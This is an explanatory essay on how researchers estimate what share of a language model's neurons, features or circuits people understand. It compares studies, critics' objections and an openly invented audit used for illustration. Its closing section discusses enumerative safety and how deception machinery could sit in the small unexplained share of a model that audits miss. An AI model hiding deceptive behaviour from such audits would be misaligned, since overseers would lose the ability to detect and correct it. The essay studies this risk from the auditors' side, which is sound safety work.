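A count of understood neurons gives every neuron the same weight, whether it can change the model's answer or is never active. Arora and colleagues found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps the model name state capitals. They asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

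### Weighting neurons by their effect

An auditor can instead weight each neuron by its effect on the output. The auditor switches neurons off one at a time, usually by fixing each at its average activation, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Then

effect-weighted share = total effect of the understood neurons / total effect of all neurons

In the invented audit, the corrected understood share was 65%. Suppose that the other 35% of neurons have on average 2.5 times the effect of the understood ones. The weighted share is

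0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35 × 2.5) = 0.65 / 1.525 ≈ 0.43

so the understood neurons carry only about 43% of the total effect. Other ratios would give very different results:

| Average effect of an opaque neuron, relative to an understood one | Effect-weighted share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 27% |

The ratio could be above or below 1. A neuron that is active in many contexts has more chances to affect the output and is harder to describe. Silent neurons shift the ratio in the opposite direction, because they are opaque and have no effect on the output.

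The raters' mistakes matter more here than in a plain count. Of the 290 neurons they accepted, about 42 are probably opaque. If an understandable neuron has an effect of 1 and an opaque one 2.5, the accepted neurons account for 353 of the sample's total effect of 607, or 58%. An auditor who weighted neurons by effect without correcting the raters' mistakes would report 58%, although understandable neurons account for only 262 of the 607, or 43%.

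The estimate is also less certain. The 65% had a range of 56% to 75%, which becomes 34% to 55% at a ratio of 2.5. The ratio could also be badly off if a few neurons account for most of the effect. A single opaque neuron with an effect of 200 in the sample would lower the share to about 33%, and a random sample of 400 out of 320,000 can easily miss such neurons. The auditor can reduce this problem by first estimating every neuron's effect, then sampling neurons with probability proportional to it. The plain percentage of that sample that passes estimates the effect-weighted share. Arora and colleagues' method makes this practical because it can estimate every neuron's effect on a given text in one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each number affects the loss.

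An average effect still depends on the texts it is averaged over, so a neuron that matters a great deal in one conversation out of a million will get almost no weight.

### Effects that don't add up

A weighted share assumes that the neurons' effects add up to a total, but often they don't. Suppose two neurons both push the model towards "Austin" and either one is enough. Switching off one changes nothing, so each gets an effect of zero, although switching off both loses the answer. If the model instead needs both neurons, switching off either one loses the answer, so each gets an effect of 100% and the two add up to 200%.

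Backup of the first kind seems to be common. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For the Dallas question, one path led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

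Arora and colleagues use a convention to make contributions add up. Their method treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear for the text in question. Where the network multiplies two numbers, the method gives each half of the credit. The contributions then have the same total in every layer, but the equal split doesn't show which number mattered more.

The auditor can also switch off neurons in groups. Humans judged only 400 neurons in the invented audit, so the auditor uses the machine's verdicts on the whole network as a rough substitute. Suppose the auditor keeps the 180,000 neurons that passed and fixes the other 140,000 at their averages, and this preserves 25% of what the neurons contribute to the model's performance. Keeping the 140,000 and fixing the 180,000 preserves 35%. The remaining 40% needs neurons from both groups. The neurons that passed therefore account for 25% to 65%,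 depending on how much of the joint 40% the auditor credits to them. The 43% falls within this range, but no experiment could establish it as the correct figure.

### The variance that SAEs explain

With SAE features, an auditor also has to ask how much of the layer the features represent at all. A common measure is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

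A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The measure gives more weight to large variations in the activations, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that copied the first number and left out the second would explain 99% of the variance but lose all the information that later layers use. A high score also doesn't mean that the features are the right ones, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial activations.

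Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied these errors in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE, so the errors aren't just random noise. A similar function predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in their size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly made large errors on the same tokens.

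The researchers then split the error into the part a linear formula could predict and the part it couldn't. The predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, as one would expect if it contained features that the smaller SAEs hadn't learned yet. In the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a given level of sparsity, even as the number of features grew by orders of magnitude. If that trend continues, adding features will never explain all the variance.

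It is less clear what the unpredictable part consists of. Engels and colleagues suspect that it isn't made of ordinary features that a larger SAE would learn. When they trained a new SAE on it, 59% of its variance remained unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and the new SAE's features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are small for two kinds of error that may be fundamentally different. The unpredictable part's constant size is stronger evidence, though it did shrink a little in some other layers.

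When the researchers added either part of the error back to the SAE's output, the model's performance recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the unpredictable part also affects performance. They tried to reduce the unpredictable part with a better method of choosing which features are active. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier in the network predicted some of it, but no more than about 10% of the total error.

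Neurons avoid this problem because they are the layer's actual activations and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer them.

### The loss that a reconstruction recovers

Researchers can test more directly whether an SAE has captured what the model uses. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text:

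loss recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3.0, and it rises to 4.0 without the layer and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 79% of the loss that removing the layer added. Bricken and colleagues report this figure for the 4,096 features in their one-layer model. An SAE with 32 times as many features (131,072) and a different sparsity setting recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more features than the last, so the features that recover 79% of the loss could be much less than 79% of what there is to understand.

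The percentage also looks high partly because the comparison is with a model that has lost the whole layer. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a more demanding comparison, with earlier checkpoints of the same model. Replacing a single MLP in Pythia-160M with a transcoder raised the loss to about that of a checkpoint that had seen only 25% of the training data. Using an SAE on the running total between layers raised it to about that of a checkpoint that had seen 10%. These results come from a different model, so they don't contradict the 79%, but they show that a reconstruction can seem close to the original even when it raises the loss to that of a model with much less training.

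Loss is an average over text, too. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens could vanish from the reconstruction without noticeably changing the result. (The same kind of measurement can also show how few neurons a model needs on each token, which is how Tigges and colleagues and later inneratom-ai used it.)

A more basic problem is that features can recover loss without anyone understanding them. A layer's own neurons recover 100% of the loss, even if nobody understands any of them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their features are necessarily interpretable, although their blinded rater found the typical one clear. They still think the 79% measures something real, because removing or forcing particular features changed the model's output in ways that matched the features' descriptions. That is good evidence about the features they tested, but it doesn't show that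 people understand 79% of the layer's computation.

An auditor could get closer to measuring how much of a model people understand by putting back only the features they understand. But the model would still receive those features' true activations. The result would therefore show how much of the computation the features carry, even if people's descriptions of them were wrong.

### How often researchers can trace a behaviour

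Another approach starts from the model's behaviour and asks how many units it takes to reproduce it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The test score m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and the faithfulness of a circuit is

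faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m for the whole model − m with no neurons)

where removing a neuron means fixing it at its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after removing the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 (about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons) came close to perfect on both measures.

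This result is striking but narrow, because the score compares two forms of one verb and doesn't cover how the model predicts that a verb comes next. The attention blocks also keep working normally, and explaining the behaviour requires knowing how the neurons interact. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

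Their account of the Dallas question shows that a readable explanation can leave out most of the neurons in a circuit. They traced 257 influential neurons, then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in ways that fitted the groups' supposed roles. The explanation is probably right about the neurons it covers, but those are only 9% of the circuit.

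Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from features using a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and replaced all of the model's MLPs with it. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

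To study a single prompt, they added the reconstruction errors back in as "error nodes" and copied the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes fill every gap. The researchers therefore measured how much of the influence on the output came from error nodes, using two scores:

- The completeness score (unrelated to Arora and colleagues' measure) is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. It was 0.80.
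- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens. It was 0.61.

The second score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. The average path had 2.3 steps, and 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37 and paths averaged 3.7 steps. 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40. By this rough calculation, a method that accounts for four-fifths of every step would account for about a tenth of a ten-step chain.

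People can't read the full graphs, so the researchers prune them, which leaves more of the computation unexplained. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another, and that selection is sometimes the main step. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

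Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimate that it gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is valuable because few researchers publish a failure rate, but it is rough. The researchers chose the prompts and judged their own success, and they say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. Some failures are also hard to classify. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned its rhymes, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan.

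Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Success on a quarter of prompts therefore does not mean that a quarter of the computation is understood. Full decomposition of this kind was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In December 2026, however, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

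### Replacing features with their descriptions

The strictest test replaces the model's real activations with the ones the descriptions predict. OpenAI's ablation score, described earlier, does this for one neuron at a time. Replacing a whole layer is much harder because the errors accumulate, and it is also expensive. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that a simple version for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

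Paulo and Belrose limited the computation by using a small model and predicting activations for only the last token of each text. Their transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia-160M had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any one token. The judge, Llama 3 8B, read a one-sentence explanation of each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be. It made about 327 million predictions to cover 10,000 texts.

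With all the features replaced, the model did about as well as a version trained on only 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero hurt performance about as much. Ignoring every explanation and predicting that no feature was ever active would have worked almost as well.

The main reason was false alarms. Specificity here is the share of inactive features that the judge correctly calls inactive.

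| Specificity | Features wrongly switched on, per token | Features really active |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 | 32 |
| 99% | about 330 | 32 |
| 99.9% | about 33 | 32 |

The judge's average specificity was around 80%, meaning it wrongly predicted that a feature was active in about 20% of the cases where it was inactive. Paulo and Belrose therefore adjusted the predictions so that each feature would be active about as often as it was in the model. This removed many false alarms but also marked some active features as inactive. Without the adjustment, replacing even 20% of the features damaged the model too much for it to work well.

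This is strong evidence that one-sentence explanations are too vague to stand in for the features they describe, but weaker evidence that the features can't be explained. The judge was a small model by current standards, and part of the damage came from the adjustment, which relied on a limited sample of predictions. When the adjustment used the true distribution of activations instead, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. Explanations with higher detection scores also had higher specificity and sensitivity, so better explanations would probably do less damage.

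The test may also require more precision than understanding does. A person can know that a feature responds to legal contracts, and correctly predict the effect of removing the feature, without being able to say whether its activation on a given token is 3 or 5.

Passing the test wouldn't prove human understanding either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Each description covers everything in one vector, whereas each of Paulo and Belrose's explanations covers one feature across many texts. The descriptions were plausible and became more informative during training. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the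 wording could carry information that no human reader would notice. Choi and colleagues had the same worry about their trained simulator.

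## Why published figures run from under 2% to about 90%

Nick Cammarata contributed to both the lowest and highest figures. He started the 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. In October 2026, as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Qwen3-32B is an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

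The second figure is about 53 times the first. Different choices in the invented audit gave results from 30% to 89%, but those numbers only illustrate the steps, so they can't show whether such choices could explain a 53-fold gap between real studies.

### The October estimate

Cammarata reports that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages come from what he calls preliminary audits, and he describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

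He also warns against relying on the number, because it changes with the depth of the layer, how weak the activations one examines are, and what one counts as a single thing. At one point he took the figure out of the essay, but early reviewers felt unanchored without even a rough one. He wants readers to treat it as a broad indication of what kind of network they are dealing with, not as something to optimise.

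In some smaller sets that he examined more closely, he judged from their strong activations that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. This figure includes poles with two related jobs, which the main estimate's 90% leaves out. Adding those poles (7%) to the 90% also gives about 97%.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends heavily on which inputs are considered "related". Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect connected things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but anyone who had watched it develop would see the second as an extension of the first.

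People can find a link between almost any two topics if they look for one. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are a partial safeguard against this, because they can show whether an offshoot grew out of an earlier job. An auditor could add a control by pairing the main job of one neuron with an offshoot of another and asking raters whether the two are related. If raters often say yes, "one main job with related offshoots" is too easy a standard to meet.

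### The two figures compared

| Choice | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Whole neuron | Pole |
| Standard | Activations predicted from a description correlate with the real ones, probably at about 0.7 or more | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Activation range | Probably the strongest texts mixed with random ones | Mainly strong activations, with no single cut-off |
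| Tools | GPT-4 writes a short description from activating texts | Newer tools, including tracing of circuits |
| Judge | A program that calculates the correlation | Goodfire's own audits |

The two studies made all six choices differently. Some of the differences are probably too small to matter much, and others could be very large.

The choice between counting poles and counting neurons is one of the smaller causes of the spread. If 90% of poles pass, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two readable poles, depending on whether the failing poles all belong to different neurons or come in pairs. The figure could be far lower if a neuron had to have the same job at both poles, but that would change the standard as well as the unit. Counting poles wouldn't have raised GPT-2's figure much either, because its neurons hardly go below zero and so barely have a negative pole.

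The standard probably matters much more. The 2022 SoLU study used an 80% rule for the strongest activations, which is fairly close to "one main job". In most of the ordinary models, about 35% of neurons passed, around 20 times OpenAI's 1.7% for language models of roughly the same period. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that having people read strong activations gives a far higher figure than having a program predict activations across a range of texts.

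If so, much of the unexplained gap is the rise from about 35% to about 90%. Cammarata attributes this improvement to better tools and modern models. His best evidence for the role of models comes from the image network InceptionV1. When he and others first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since changed the network's design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. He also retrained the original design and still got messy deep layers, so newer tools alone don't explain the change.

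This is close to a controlled experiment, and it is strong evidence that design affects how readable neurons are. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the small versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, instead of several unrelated concepts. But InceptionV1 recognises images, and we can't tell from this result how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B comes from design. The nearest equivalent for language models is the SoLU study, in which one design change raised the share of readable neurons from 35% to 60% in the smaller models, though the change may also have hidden some concepts from the raters.

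Cammarata goes further and concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind. This removes a famous example of superposition but doesn't rule it out in language models, where the evidence is separate.

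Better tools can raise a score even when the network and the measure stay the same. *NeuronScope* uses agents that revise their descriptions of a neuron after comparing them with its activations, and reports higher correlations than earlier single-pass methods on three open language models. Part of the gain may come from allowing several descriptions per neuron, which also loosens the standard.

Some evidence from 2024 also indicates how far newer models and tools could have raised the 2023 figure under a similar standard. Choi and colleagues scored machine-written descriptions of Llama neurons, using a judge prompted the way OpenAI had prompted GPT-4, and the average score was 0.38. If no score was negative, at most 54% of those neurons could have reached 0.7 (0.38 / 0.7), and the real share was probably much lower. Reaching 90% under that standard would have required another large improvement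 between 2024 and 2026, which is possible, but a more lenient standard is the simpler explanation for much of the gap.

Less is known about the effect of the judge. Goodfire's researchers made the estimate while developing the hypothesis it supports. This is normal for early work, but they may have judged generously. The correction for raters' mistakes described earlier gives an idea of the possible effect. If judges accept every pole that really has one main job, an observed share of 90% means a true share of 86% if they also accept 30% of the other poles, 80% if they accept 50%, and 50% if they accept 80%. Fairly ordinary mistakes could therefore inflate the estimate by ten points, but judges would have to be very generous to turn a low share into 90%.

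### What Goodfire's companion paper adds

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts, whereas Qwen3-32B is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its neurons. Cammarata says the two kinds of model seem roughly similar, but because the paper studied a different model, it doesn't directly check the 90% figure.

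The paper tests for three problems that could have made neurons a hopeless unit to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might be strongly active on inputs too varied for a short description, or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict their activity.

For the first, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts on each token, and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would mean that the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability on average.

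The test keeps a different set of neurons on each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of neurons are unnecessary. It does support judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. But the test is better evidence of how many neurons matter at once than of whether people can understand them, because a strongly active neuron can still be impossible to understand, and the 320 neurons kept in a layer could jointly carry meaning that none of them carries alone.

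The 92.2% also leaves out part of the network. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and the researchers left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted, which implies that this expert has about 500 neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still a small share but about 1.5 times the original 7.8%.

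The second test concerned the neurons' roles. Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits that a neuron takes part in, including the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They then grouped these circuits into modes, each a different kind of job. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. The others had a few important modes. They describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

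"The majority" is a weaker claim than 90%, but compatible with it. The figure also depends on how minor modes are treated. One neuron in the paper has a main mode about Colorado and a rare one about tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good description for most purposes, because the rare mode contributes little on average, but a poor one for explaining what the model does with a weather warning.

This part of the paper includes random-direction baselines. If the same procedure found as few modes in random directions as in neurons, the low number would not be evidence that neurons are special. The comparison matters because annotators in the BERT study saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

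For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then evaluated in several ways. In the best-known result, a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages where a neuron is active from random text with 95% accuracy. A judge with that accuracy can still raise many false alarms when a neuron is seldom active, as the section on machine scoring explained.

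The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If only 80% of the damage could be undone, for instance, the simulated activations would undo 58% of the total (0.73 × 0.80).

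This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what matters about strong activations. It goes beyond the yes-or-no test because the judge must predict how active the neuron is on each token. But the other neurons keep their real activations, so small errors cannot build up. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a whole layer of features with predictions from short explanations, the model did about as badly as if the layer were missing. The two studies used very different models and judges, and the 73% cannot be used to predict what would happen if simulated values replaced thousands of neurons at once.

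A model also used the agents' descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such texts. But this tests only the strongest activations, and a text written to fit the Colorado description would not reveal the tornado mode.

Together, these results make the October essay more credible, because they show that descriptions of neurons can be useful in the range where the neurons have most of their effect. They don't confirm the essay's percentage, because they don't show what share of poles independent raters would say have one main job.

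### Why Anthropic's 1% measures something else

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap published a study under the Anthropic Fellows Program that also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Because this is a share of sampled cases, it doesn't imply that 99% of neurons are understood, and it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's estimate.

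The subtraction would be wrong for several reasons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's running total, whereas most earlier studies were about what activates it. The "John" neuron described earlier would count as a mixture in a study of inputs, but not in a study of outputs.

The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so it can't by itself show how many neurons contribute two unrelated concepts. The figure would be 1% if every neuron did so on one occasion in 100. It would also be 1% if one neuron in 100 always did so and the others never did, provided that the sample covered all neurons equally.

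A neuron that doesn't mix two unrelated concepts might still contribute something that nobody can put into words. To measure how much of a network is understood, researchers need to count the contributions that people can interpret, and a low rate of mixed contributions is only part of that.

The finding does address the worry that a single neuron pushes the model in several unrelated directions whenever it is active. Shone and Dunlap also tested two other old objections. One was that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, so people would have to learn to read every layer separately. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, but found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

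These results, from a different organisation, fit Cammarata's general picture. They also help explain why so many neurons seemed confusing in older studies, which focused mostly on inputs. But they don't provide a second estimate of the 90%, because the unit and the standard are both different.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

All of the sparsity results in Goodfire's paper come from one model. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

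In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
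| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The last column shows that the amount of work can grow even as the percentage falls. If every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one per second would need about 79 hours to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses on a single token, and about four hours for the smallest model. The column doesn't show which family becomes more complicated fastest, because the families cover different ranges of size.

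Part of the increase may come from the test's limit, which allows the loss to rise by 2.9%. That is a smaller absolute rise for a model with a lower loss. If a small model had a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, the small model's loss could rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. Larger models usually have lower losses, so the test requires their predictions to be preserved more exactly. This is unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase, but repeating the test with the same absolute limit for every model would be a useful check.

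Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits, in which about 100 neurons controlled the choice between two forms of a verb. Their result is compatible with these figures because a circuit for one choice only has to preserve that choice, while the pruned models have to keep nearly all of their predictive ability.

The title of the follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean*, claims more than its evidence supports. The study measured how many neurons a model needs, but didn't test whether people can understand those neurons. A network could use 286,000 neurons per token and still have one clear job for each. The follow-up does weaken the suggestion that sparsity makes a large model easy to follow as a whole.

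### The critics and Cammarata's replies

Most of the well-known objections came in October, before Goodfire or Anthropic had published their technical results. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises those that MIT Technology Review reported:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as not much more than a hunch, and said that the basic problems are as hard as before.
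- Jacob Hilton put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives people outside the field unrealistic ideas about it.
- Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but said that it doesn't change the big picture of interpretability much.

Potts's description of the percentage was fair at the time, since Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis. It is less fair now, because the companion paper includes measurements that other people can try to repeat, and inneratom-ai has already extended one of them. The second half of the objection is stronger, because readable neurons don't by themselves explain how thousands of them interact.

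Hilton's figure is hard to assess as a measurement, because "inner workings" could refer to several different totals. But a simple calculation shows how a very low figure could be compatible with Cammarata's. Suppose that 90% of poles are readable, that the unreadable ones are scattered at random, and that a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, as in the verb example. The circuit will contain ten unreadable neurons on average. The chance that it contains none is

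0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 0.003%. If only the 3% or so that Cammarata calls not yet understood count as unreadable, the chance rises to about 5%. So somebody who requires a complete account of each behaviour could arrive at almost nothing, while somebody who counts poles arrives at 90%. (Hilton didn't necessarily have this calculation in mind, and people can often explain the main steps of a circuit without understanding every neuron in it.)

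Nanda's response reflects a different view of what interpretability research is for. About ten months before the essay, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. For a team with that aim, a higher percentage of readable neurons, even an accurate one, is useful mainly when it makes some practical task easier.

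Cammarata conceded part of this, according to the same news summary. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He defended the essay as a hopeful message for an AI safety community short on optimism, and said that technical results on modern language models would follow.

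The remark about combinations is the most important of these replies because it concerns the critics' main disagreement with the 90% figure. If neurons mostly act independently, describing them one by one describes much of the network. But if much of the meaning lies in combinations, people could correctly describe nearly every pole and still miss a large part of the computation. Neither the pole count nor the pruning test can show which is closer to the truth.

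In a post, testingthewaters also objects that the results depend on the collection of texts, and points out that outsiders can't check whether the methods work on companies' unpublished models. Still, testingthewaters thinks it fairly reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

### The comparison that is still missing

In its November post, inneratom-ai promised a labelling study to test the 90% claim and said the results would come soon. As of 5 December 2026, a week later, the study doesn't seem to have appeared.

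Such a study could check whether independent raters also arrive at about 90% for Qwen3-32B. To explain the gap with the 2023 figure, it would have to apply both methods to both GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B. Published work includes only two of those four results, the old method on GPT-2 and the new one on Qwen3-32B, so nobody can separate the effect of the network from the effect of the method.

Even with all four results, the answer might not be a single number. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit also examines an older network, and scores both networks with the human raters and a 2023-style machine test.

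| | 2023-style machine test | Human raters, corrected for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 2% | 40% |
| Audited network | 12% | 65% |

The total gap is 63 percentage points, from 2% to 65%. If the auditor changes the network first and then the method, the network accounts for 10 points and the method for 53. In the opposite order, the method accounts for 38 points and the network for 25. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the gap between the networks is larger under one method than under the other. In either order, the method accounts for most of the total gap.

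## Whether a higher percentage makes a model safer to rely on

If researchers could list every unit in a model and say what each one does, they could check that none serves a dangerous purpose, such as deceiving users. Anthropic researchers proposed a version of this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and it became known as enumerative safety. A complete list might show that the model has no machinery for deception, whatever the input. Testing can't show this because it covers only the inputs someone tried.

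If that is the goal, the understood share measures progress towards it, and a model at 90% is closer to being safe to rely on than one at 65%. But the argument works only if people understand practically every unit and describe it correctly, the danger is visible in single units, and the units do the same things on untested inputs.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that none of the 400 neurons in the invented audit looks dangerous. If a share p of the network's neurons were dangerous, the chance of drawing 400 harmless ones would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

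p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.75% of the neurons are dangerous, which is 2,400 of the 320,000. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the sample size.)

A sample that measures the understood share to within five points is therefore almost useless for finding something rare.

| Dangerous neurons in the network | Chance that a sample of 400 includes one | Neurons to examine for a 95% chance |
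|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 95% | 400 |
| 100 | 12% | 9,400 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 83,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 304,000 |

The 0.75% limit also depends on the raters recognising a dangerous neuron if they saw one, and they could describe only 250 of the 400. Finding nothing dangerous among those 250 gives a limit of 3/250, or 1.2%, of the roughly 200,000 neurons that raters could describe. That is again 2,400 neurons, but this limit doesn't cover the other 120,000.

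Machines can remove the sampling problem. Choi and colleagues have already used them to describe every MLP neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model. If an AI judge read descriptions of all 320,000 neurons and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, people would have to check about 3,200 false alarms. At four minutes each, this would take a little over 200 hours, which a company could easily manage. It would be much harder to find the dangerous neurons that the judge doesn't flag because their descriptions are missing or wrong.

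### How much the last few per cent matter

In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin suggested that even if people understood 90% of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. Cammarata lists 2% to 4% of poles as not yet understood, which would be 12,800 to 25,600 poles in a network the size of the invented one.

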